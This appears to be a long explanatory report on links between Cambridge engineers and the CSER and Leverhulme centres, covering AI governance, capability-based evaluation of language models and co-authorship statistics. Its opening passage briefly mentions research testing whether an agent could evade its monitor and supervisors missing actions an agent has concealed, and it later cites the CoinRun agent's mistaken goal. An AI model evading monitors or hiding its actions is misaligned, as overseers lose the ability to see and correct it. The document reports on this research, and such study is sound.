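One technical challenge concerns language models that act as agents, using tools and carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions. Instructions in ordinary language leave a lot unsaid, so an agent may follow a request in a way its user never wanted. It may also keep learning after release, so earlier safety tests could miss abilities it acquires later. The website *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* illustrates the difficulty with an agent whose performance fell sharply when researchers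 replaced GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have been better at learning from feedback, or more capable in general. The difference matters for safety testing because only the first explanation suggests that the agent will keep improving in use.

Anwar and colleagues wanted better ways to monitor such agents and to test whether an agent could evade its monitor. The 2026 research on software developers addresses the human part of this problem by studying what supervisors do. The technical part still needs work, because even a careful supervisor can miss an action that an agent has concealed.

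#### Governing AI across borders

One governance problem is that laws are national but the technology crosses borders. The agenda considers several solutions. An international organisation could certify that states meet common standards. The European Union's rules could spread because companies find it cheaper to follow one set everywhere. A treaty open to countries outside Europe could serve some of the same purposes. Each could help, but several overlapping bodies might also make agreement harder, and distrust between the United States and China could prevent it. The authors hoped that contact between scientists in different countries would prepare the way for agreement between governments.

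Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences later led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). Its experts and contributors came from institutions including Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Southampton. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) published a second report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. These reports show that Chinese and European researchers could work together for more than a year on a politically sensitive subject. They do not bind any government, so they advance the dialogue the agenda called for but not the enforceable international rules.

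### Surveys, arguments and experiments

Krueger's group and the centres worked together mostly on surveys and position papers. Authors' roles in the three papers also suggest this, though the sample is small. In the CoinRun paper, every author helped to design or run experiments, develop the definition or write the text. The agenda could include advisers who did much less, because its chapters were largely independent. Researchers with ties to the centres did their own technical work mainly in AI evaluation, the speciality of Burden and Hernández-Orallo.

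The engineers Krueger and Langosco co-wrote all three papers, and Chan and Maharaj, both from outside Cambridge, co-wrote the later two. From the centres, Burden worked only on the second paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh only on the third. The collaboration looks more like a research group inviting suitable people to each project than a standing team from both sides.

No joint research paper from 2025 or 2026 is known outside evaluation, either from former members of Krueger's group or from other Cambridge engineers. Such papers are easy to miss because authors often give their affiliation only as "University of Cambridge", as nearly all did in 2023 and 2024. The two reports with Zeng are the centres' clearest collaborations with outside researchers in those years, but both are about governance, and no Cambridge engineer is known to have contributed to either.

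## AI evaluation research inside the Leverhulme Centre

The Leverhulme Centre also does its own technical work on AI evaluation, which measures what an AI system can do and how reliably it does it. Researchers in its Kinds of Intelligence programme helped build a virtual arena for testing artificial agents and run a competition in it. In April 2026, they and their partners published a method in *Nature* for predicting which questions a language model will answer correctly. Few of the people involved came from Cambridge's engineering or computer science departments.

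### Psychologists, philosophers and a professor from Valencia

The programme started from the problem that researchers had no settled account of intelligence, which made it hard to judge how close machines were to matching people. On an early project page, the University of Cambridge described the ultimate aim as a map of possible intelligences, whether biological, artificial or hybrid. Such a map would improve forecasts of general AI and assessments of its benefits and risks.

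The page lists ten people, none with a stated post in either technical department. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, directed the programme, and Lucy Cheke was in the Department of Psychology. Much of the computing expertise came from outside Cambridge. José Hernández-Orallo was a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Valencia. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, and Matthew Crosby, a postdoctoral researcher, were at Imperial College London, and Shanahan also worked for DeepMind. The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation provided the funding.

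Cheke later became director, according to her speaker's biography from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She had long experience of adapting tests from one species to another. According to a second OECD biography, she adapted a memory task designed for food-hiding birds to look for memory problems in people, and a puzzle designed for rooks to study how children learn about causes.

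Over time the centre gained its own technical researchers. John Burden, who has a doctorate in computer science from the University of York, now co-directs the programme with Henry Shevlin. He also has a research post at CSER, according to CHIA's *John Burden*, so he links the two centres more closely than most of their staff do. Hernández-Orallo is the Leverhulme Centre's Director of Research and is on partial leave from Valencia, according to CHIA's *José Hernández-Orallo*. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who works on evaluating language models, lists the Leverhulme Centre as his only affiliation in recent papers. None of the three is known to also hold a post in Cambridge's engineering or computer science department.

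The *Kinds of intelligence* programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists RECOG-AI, a two-year project that ran from 2021 to 2023 with money from DARPA, the American military research agency. The project aimed to provide a framework and tests for measuring the capabilities of AI systems. The programme thus had its own funding for technical work and could hire people without going through the Engineering Department.

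### Animal tests for artificial agents

Psychologists cannot ask animals what they understand, so they usually build a situation in which an animal that understands something will behave differently from one that does not. In a radial maze, for instance, several arms lead out from a central point, and each holds food. An animal that remembers which arms it has visited will not go back to the empty ones.

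*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) applied this approach to software. Agents move around a simulated arena containing rewards, which stand in for food, and building blocks that researchers can combine into more complicated tests. To test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, a researcher could make the food disappear behind a block and see whether the agent looks for it. The researchers wanted such tests because agents had outperformed humans on particular problems but generalised poorly to new ones.

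Tests of AI agents need controls as much as tests of animals do. The agent in the CoinRun experiment seemed to be chasing a coin until the researchers moved it. Comparative psychologists have spent over a century designing experiments to catch similar mistakes about animals. A single success proves little if the agent could have found the food by always turning left. A set of related tests that vary the food's position and the layout can rule that explanation out.

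The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, used the arena to compare agents from different developers. Entrants had to train an agent for unseen tests drawn from ten categories of animal cognition, so they had to create their own practice tasks, with enough variety to train it broadly. Hernández-Orallo was one of the organisers.

Even the best agents were far worse than a human child in seven of the ten categories, according to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a later environment based on the same idea. The exceptions were food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity (the sense of how many things there are). The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since a child has years of experience with solid objects and an agent has only the training its developers gave it. But the organisers had chosen animals as the standard, and animals manage many such tasks without special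 training.

The arena remained in use after the competition. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) introduced a version that was more engaging for human players and more complex for AI systems. They tested several agents on it, including Dreamer-v3, then among the strongest systems that learn by trial and error. By then the standard set of tests contained 900 tasks. Cheke and two other co-authors were in the Department of Psychology, and Halina was also a co-author. Researchers in psychology and philosophy have sustained the work for years, with no named contribution from Cambridge's machine learning groups.

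### What an average score leaves out

A similar difficulty soon arose with language models. In *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, written for the centre's website, Voudouris noted that they can answer questions about law and mathematics but then fail when a problem changes slightly. Developers usually report a model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics competition. A user cannot tell from that figure whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard.

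In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in 2023, Burnell, Schellaert, Burden, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and 11 others objected to reporting results as averages and to developers' failure to release results for individual questions. Burden went further in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), calling the common evaluation methods fundamentally inadequate for judging whether a system is safe. He recommended learning from the cognitive sciences, which have a long tradition of assessing intelligence in different species.

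Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that researchers from different backgrounds had developed separate approaches to evaluation, often using conflicting terms and knowing little of one another's work.

### Rating the demands of a question

The programme's most developed alternative is capability-based evaluation, which tries to measure abilities that stay the same whichever test a model takes. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first rate each test question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand.

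Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Both can distort a score, because a model may have memorised a common question, and ten easy sums will produce more mistakes than one even though they require no harder mathematics. The researchers also recorded the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

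Psychologists often tell children a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, then ask where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

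The final version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Nature* under the same title. It covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question on 18 scales, because people could not have rated them all, and produced 289,944 ratings. Five authors checked a sample of 900, with three people rating each item and then discussing large disagreements. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

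The ratings show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their designers intended. A civil service examination presented as a test of logical reasoning depended more on knowledge of applied and social sciences. A test of medical calculation mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered its intended abilities well and avoided testing others.

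### Estimating an ability

The researchers put the questions to 15 language models, six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were studying. They plotted each model's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.

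A simplified case with a single ability shows the arithmetic. Let *a* be the model's ability, *d* the demand of the question and *P* the probability of a correct answer:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*)))

Suppose that *a* = 3. At demand 2 the difference is 1, and *P* is about 0.73. At demand 3 the difference is zero and *P* is 0.50, and at demand 4 *P* falls to about 0.27. A model with an ability of 3 therefore fails half the time at level 3 and more than a quarter of the time at level 2, so the score does not mean that it can handle everything up to level 3.

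Tripling the weight of the difference in the formula would make the curve steeper, raising the probability at demand 2 to about 0.95 and making the model far more predictable. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and much flatter ones for knowledge of the social sciences, where a model's ability is a weaker guide to whether it will get a given question right.

Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would have fallen below 40, but the model's success rate at each level of difficulty, and so its ability score, would have stayed the same. The ability score also does not depend on which other models took the test. Many methods borrowed from human psychology lack this advantage,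 because they estimate ability by comparing the members of a group, and the group of leading AI models changes every few months.

When a question requires several abilities, the weakest of them can decide the outcome. In an example from the 2025 version, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and its strength in the third cannot make up for that.

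This helps to explain why some researchers report that language models can reason and others report that they cannot. A small DeepSeek model with reasoning abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 scored very differently on two benchmarks presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose reasoning demands are typically 2 or less, and 13.3 per cent on a set of olympiad problems with demands of about 4 and sometimes 5.

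Larger models generally scored higher on knowledge, although the gains shrank among the largest. Models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, tasks that involve understanding other minds.

### Predicting success on new questions

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each language model. The assessor uses a question's 18 demand ratings and guessing figure to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly, without running the model.

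They judged the assessors mainly by AUROC, which is the probability that an assessor gives a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. The average across the 15 models was 0.84 when the new questions came from familiar tasks, 0.81 when whole tasks were missing from the training data, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were missing.

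A much larger assessor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It also took around 300 hours on a specialised chip, while the simpler assessor took about four seconds on a laptop processor once the ratings existed. The simpler assessor's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

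Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the company's account of the research, claims about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The *Nature* paper reports an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and Microsoft probably took this number and misdescribed it as accuracy on new tasks. The figure of 0.75 for new benchmarks better indicates how the method would work in an unfamiliar setting. That is high enough to help decide which questions to send to a person, but too low to guarantee that a model will succeed at any one of them.

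### Limits of the method

The scales cover only English text. They leave out robots, images and most of what an agent does during a long task with tools. The researchers also removed more than a quarter of their original 21,996 questions, mostly because the answers looked wrong or ambiguous or because two AI graders disagreed on them. This made the measurements cleaner, but much professional work consists of problems without an agreed answer.

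Few of the questions were at level 5 or above, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of all the questions correctly, and some of the estimated abilities exceed 5 only because the researchers extended the curve. The o1 version they tested dated from December 2024, more than a year before the paper came out. Developers have since released much more capable models, and measuring them would require harder questions and higher levels on the scales.

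The claim that the scales are absolute is also weaker because Zhou and colleagues chose the levels using a rule of thumb about how many people could answer, and left proper calibration for later. Using GPT-4o as the rater is less of a problem, because DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well, at 0.83, and produced similarly good predictions, though a much smaller model did worse.

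An ability profile can show that a model is likely to fail at a task or knows enough to be dangerous, but not what the model will try to do, which is the method's largest gap for safety. A profile of the CoinRun agent would have recorded its skill at avoiding obstacles but not its wrong goal. The researchers hope to add scales for safety, fairness and propensities, meaning a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways.

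### How much came from Cambridge engineers

The 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues has 26 authors. The table uses the affiliations listed in the paper's supplementary information and counts people with several affiliations in more than one row.

| Affiliation | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | Zhou, Pacchiardi, Zhang, Prunty, Burden, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo | 7 |
| Technical University of Valencia | Zhou, Martínez-Plumed, Moros-Daval, Jiang-Chen, Casares, Mehrbakhsh, Hernández-Orallo | 7 |
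| Microsoft Research Asia | Zhou, Zhao, Huang, Xie | 4 |
| Cambridge Department of Psychology or Psychometrics Centre | Zhang, Cheke, Sun, Stillwell | 4 |
| Cambridge Department of Engineering | Collins | 1 |
| Cambridge linguistics department | Li | 1 |
| Other institutions | Zhou, Sánchez-García, Zu, Cebrian, Wang, Henderson, Wu, Kyllonen | 8 |

Katherine Collins, Weller's doctoral student, is the only author from Engineering, and no author listed Computer Science. Her authorship makes the study a joint paper, and as fourth author she may well have done a good deal of the work. But Valencia had as many authors as the Leverhulme Centre, and Hernández-Orallo and the first author, Lexin Zhou, belonged to both. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the research as led by Cambridge. Microsoft's account credits its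 own researchers, Princeton and Valencia, but not Cambridge.

Collins also co-wrote *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins et al., 2025) with Hernández-Orallo, Weller and Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's academic director. The paper covers the risks of AI systems that work with people on complex reasoning. Collins and Weller listed the university and the centre as their affiliations, but not Engineering. The evaluation researchers' known links with Cambridge engineers in 2025 and 2026 therefore ran through Weller and Collins, the supervisor and student who already had ties to the centre.

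### Safety papers and workshops with CSER

Hernández-Orallo had worked with CSER's researchers for longer. In 2020 he, Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others published a paper that matched kinds of AI technique to the safety problems they raise. The website *José Hernández-Orallo* lists it among several joint publications. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote a 2021 paper with Hernández-Orallo and Cheke on what makes an intelligence general, and a 2022 paper with Hernández-Orallo and Burden on how useful and safe a language model is when ordinary people write the prompts.

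A policy researcher from CSER wrote these papers with people who could design and run tests. Hernández-Orallo and Burden also listed CSER among their affiliations in the 2023 *Science* article. The two centres had a working partnership between technical and governance researchers on AI evaluation that did not need the Engineering Department.

Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to organise SafeAI, a series of workshops at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They co-edited the papers from the first workshop, held in Honolulu in January 2019 (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*). The other editors came from a French research institute, the University of Liverpool and Lockheed Martin, an American arms and aerospace company.

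The organisers wanted to bring together people worried about faults in existing machines and people worried about much more powerful ones. The opening slides for the New York meeting, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), describe a programme of theoretical and practical work, with short-term and long-term perspectives, alongside ethical and legal questions. This was close to the mixture that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre had been founded to encourage.

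Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo were both still organisers in 2022, when the workshop took place online (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the next year's summary, lists only Hernández-Orallo of the two as an author. From 2019 to 2022 Ó hÉigeartaigh was the only organiser who gave Cambridge as his affiliation, while Hernández-Orallo gave Valencia. The workshops introduced CSER to engineers in industry and at other universities, but did not serve as a meeting place for Cambridge researchers, who already worked a mile apart.

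### Use by governments and laboratories

Governments have sought the evaluation researchers' advice more visibly than they have used their methods. Hernández-Orallo sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*. He also co-wrote a 2026 article in *Science*, led by that office, on how much risk evaluation different AI systems should have to undergo. The same year, he reviewed parts of the International AI Safety Report. He joined the American government's consortium on AI safety through his institute in Valencia.

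His work with companies has been more practical. He helped red-team GPT-4. Microsoft supported the general-scales study with a research grant, and its laboratory in Asia has since begun another project with him, AgentGuard. With funding from Open Philanthropy, he, Pacchiardi and Cheke are developing a set of data science tests for AI agents at the Leverhulme Centre.

The team published the ratings and the results for every question, so other researchers can use the scales without asking. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions, so that developers could evaluate a model with less computing power. Microsoft suggests that the method could become a standard for policymaking and security audits. There is no public sign that a government has written the scales into a rule, or that an AI developer has used an ability profile to decide whether to release a model.

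## Why technical and governance work divide, and a count for Cambridge

Cambridge engineers and researchers from the two centres have published together only occasionally, usually with Weller or David Krueger involved. Plausible reasons are that the two sides publish in different places, their employers may reward different work, and short grants leave little time to learn another field. Researchers also disagree about whether AI's present harms or its long-term risks deserve more attention.

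### Publishing, careers and money

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, in short papers that present a method or an experiment. Langosco and Krueger could submit the CoinRun experiment to such a conference, but a 100-page report on criminals and drones had no obvious place there. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and noted that researchers often discuss the newest work in preprints and blog posts. These differences make joint work less convenient but do not prevent it. *Science*, *Nature* and the FAccT conference have published papers by Cambridge engineers and researchers from the centres.

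The effect of promotion criteria is harder to judge. An engineer probably gains little from a place far down the author list of a policy report, as Weller had in 2020. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, attribute the gap between those two fields to separate conferences, funding and departments, and mention that researchers who cross it face serious professional disadvantages. However, they measured co-authorship, not career outcomes. A direct test would compare the promotions of similar engineers who did and did not write with the centres.

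Short grants explain at most part of the divide. CSER's Templeton grant lasted three years and the RECOG-AI project two, which is a short time for people who first have to learn each other's methods. But the Leverhulme Centre began with a ten-year grant, and the clearest result in the Engineering Department was a single studentship under Weller. The purpose of the funding seems to have mattered more than its length. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left open how far funding from companies, charities and governments encourages conflict or co-operation between research communities.

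### Present harms and long-term risks

The disagreement about priorities has received the most discussion, some of it from people at the two centres. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing AI and its immediate successors, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to the much more powerful systems that might follow.

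Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called this split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). Both worked at the centres, so they had a stake in the question. The paper gives each side a reason to read the other's work. Policies, research directions and partnerships built around today's problems could affect how well people handle more advanced AI. People working on privacy or bias could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead.

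A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the terms of the debate. Whittlestone was at the Leverhulme Centre and Prunkl at Oxford. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future.
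- **Certainty:** whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and people can combine them in different ways. A researcher might study how today's data collection could change expectations of privacy for generations. This question involves both current capabilities and long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that a two-way split would lead researchers to neglect such questions. They placed most of their own work in this area and described the Leverhulme Centre's work as covering a much wider range.

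The split also leads people to argue without addressing each other's claims. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not a threat because few of them expected it soon, but Bostrom's case for concern did not depend on its arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger now. Other disputes are about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations, or about facts, such as how fast AI will improve. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state their assumptions on these questions openly.

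None of the four choices separates technical from governance work. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated that split as a different way of dividing the field, by discipline. An engineer and a lawyer can both worry about extreme risks from advanced AI but share no methods.

The disagreement over priorities is also a poor explanation of who worked together at Cambridge. Weller, whose programme dealt mainly with systems already in use, wrote more policy publications with CSER's researchers than Krueger did, even though Krueger shared CSER's concern about extinction.

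*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay on the University of Cambridge's website, comes closer to explaining why governance researchers need engineers. It criticises near-term research for reacting to scandals after the damage is done, and long-term research for being too abstract to guide present decisions. It recommends studying the next five to 15 years, when the effects of AI may be predictable but still possible to change. This requires "more direct and prolonged engagement from the AI research community", because people without technical knowledge have poor intuitions about what future systems will do. The essay also calls for new forecasting methods that combine deep expertise with wide participation, since existing ones tend to favour one or the other.

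### The case for staying separate

Closer collaboration is not always better. Even the essay on the medium term says only that the field as a whole should diversify, not every group. Specialists can study their subject in more depth, and a governance researcher who does not depend on engineers for authorship or money may find it easier to propose rules that engineers dislike.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which AI ethics and AI safety researchers deal with each other: open confrontation, refusal to engage, coexistence, and "critical bridging", which means working on shared problems while being honest about disagreements. In coexistence, one group might handle fairness and the other alignment, with neither asking how the two interact. Coexistence helps hold a coalition together and keep both subjects visible, but it also lets each group reinvent the other's ideas, and problems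 that fall between them may get no attention.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging but accept that some disagreements cannot be resolved, and that a compromise could weaken rules or help a company look responsible without changing what it does. In those cases, confrontation may be more useful.

People can also agree on a measure without settling their deeper differences. *Bridging the gap*, an AI policy article in Cambridge's repository, proposes that the near-term and long-term camps borrow an idea from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One person might want outside audits to catch racial bias, while another might want them to catch dangerous abilities. The 2020 report on verifiable claims worked a little like this, since not every author endorsed all of it.

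### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The researchers scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. A paper that scored 1 was purely about safety, and one that scored 0 was purely about ethics. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed. The researchers then scored authors by combining the scores of their papers, and studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

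According to Roytburg and Miller, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors who were both in safety or both in ethics. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

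These figures are evidence of some separation, but less than the paper claims. When the labels were shuffled, 52.9 per cent of the paths still went through the top 1 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors. An appendix to the 2025 version shows that only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other in five steps. By that measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

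A deeper problem with the figure of 83.1 per cent is that the authors' labels come from the papers themselves. A philosopher and an engineer who wrote two safety papers together, and nothing else, would both count as safety researchers, so their collaboration would count as within one field. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. The study also does not explain how it assigned mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of those with at least two papers. It must have assigned some of them to a side, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have shared a paper, which would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once.

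### A different divide

Safety and ethics both include technical and governance work, as four examples from Cambridge researchers show, so even a perfect measure of the gap between the two fields would not answer the question about Cambridge.

| | Mainly AI ethics | Mainly AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical work** | Bhatt and Weller's experiments on explanation tools that can hide bias | The CoinRun experiment |
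| **Governance work** | Rewards for outsiders who find bias in an AI system | Controls on the compute used to train dangerous models |

The ethics and safety keywords also each include both technical and governance work. Roytburg and Miller listed "AI regulation" under ethics and "AI arms race" under safety, though both are subjects for governance researchers. They counted "bias mitigation" as ethics and "mechanistic interpretability" as safety, though both usually involve technical work. The divide between ethics and safety does overlap somewhat with the one between governance and technical work. The instructions for the language model described safety as a set of technical challenges and put governance under ethics.

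Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 3,550 papers and found that both AI ethics and AI safety research deal with weak governance. Ethics researchers mostly wanted rules that assign responsibility for harm, while safety researchers focused more on making systems reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed CSER as an AI safety organisation, along with companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. They also classed every FAccT paper as ethics, which would include the 2023 paper in which Krueger, Burden and others warned about losing control of AI systems.

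Most of the joint work at Cambridge would not appear in Roytburg and Miller's data, which cover only conference papers and so leave out the policy reports and the articles in *Science* and *Nature*.

### An E-I index for Cambridge

A count for Cambridge can classify people by where they work, which does not depend on whom they write with. The E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern proposed in 1988, compares links between groups with links inside them. *Krackhardt’s EI-index* gives the formula, in which *E* is the number of external links and *I* the number of internal ones:

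E-I = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

The result is −1 if every link is within a group and +1 if every link is between groups. Here the groups are Cambridge engineers and researchers from the two centres. Each pair of people from these groups on a paper counts as one link, and authors from elsewhere do not count.

The 2018 report on malicious use had four CSER authors and no Cambridge engineers. Four people form six pairs, all within one group, so the score is (0 − 6) / 6 = −1.

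The 2021 *Science* article had two authors from each group, Avin and Belfield from one and Weller and Krueger from the other. These four people form six pairs, four between the groups and two within them, so the score is (4 − 2) / 6, or about +0.33. The same method works for two later publications.

| Publication | Authors from the centres | Engineers | Pairs between groups | Pairs within groups | E-I |
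|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious-use report, 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1.00 |
| *Science* article, 2021 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Compute report, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.33 |
| *Nature* article on AI evaluation, 2026 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 21 | −0.50 |

A positive score does not necessarily mean that people worked closely together, because any paper with two authors from each side scores +0.33, even if they never met. Larger teams score lower even when they are balanced. With *n* authors on each side, the index is 1 / (2*n* − 1), which gives +1 for one author from each side and +0.05 for ten.

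The index for the same four people also depends on how the count treats those with two affiliations. Weller listed both Engineering and the Leverhulme Centre on the *Science* article. If he counts as a centre researcher, three pairs are between the groups and three within them, and the score falls from positive to zero. Krueger was later a CSER affiliate, and counting him as a centre researcher too would lower the score to −1, which means complete separation.

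Counting Weller in only one group hides the several affiliations that make him useful as a link. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study by social science doctoral students of 200 AI safety papers, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held the co-authorship network together.

A researcher's employer also doesn't always indicate the kind of work they do. Several people from the Leverhulme Centre who co-wrote the *Nature* article do technical research, so the article's score of −0.50 reflects a shortage of Cambridge engineers, not of technical work.

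Four hand-picked papers cannot show how often the two sides collaborate. Three of them were chosen because they were joint papers, and the table omits the many papers that each side wrote alone. The pairs in the table total 13 between the groups and 30 within them, for a score of about −0.40. Without the *Nature* article, the score would be −0.20.

Full publication lists would correct this if they covered everyone who worked in the two departments' machine learning groups and the two centres, with the dates of their posts and one rule for affiliates. Researchers could then compare the number of links between the groups with the number expected by chance from the groups' sizes, see whether the same pairs kept writing together, and count the links that would remain without Weller. They could also calculate joint papers as a share of each side's output, and the two shares could be very different.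 Ten joint papers would be 10 per cent of the output of a centre that had published 100 papers, but 1 per cent for a department that had published 1,000.
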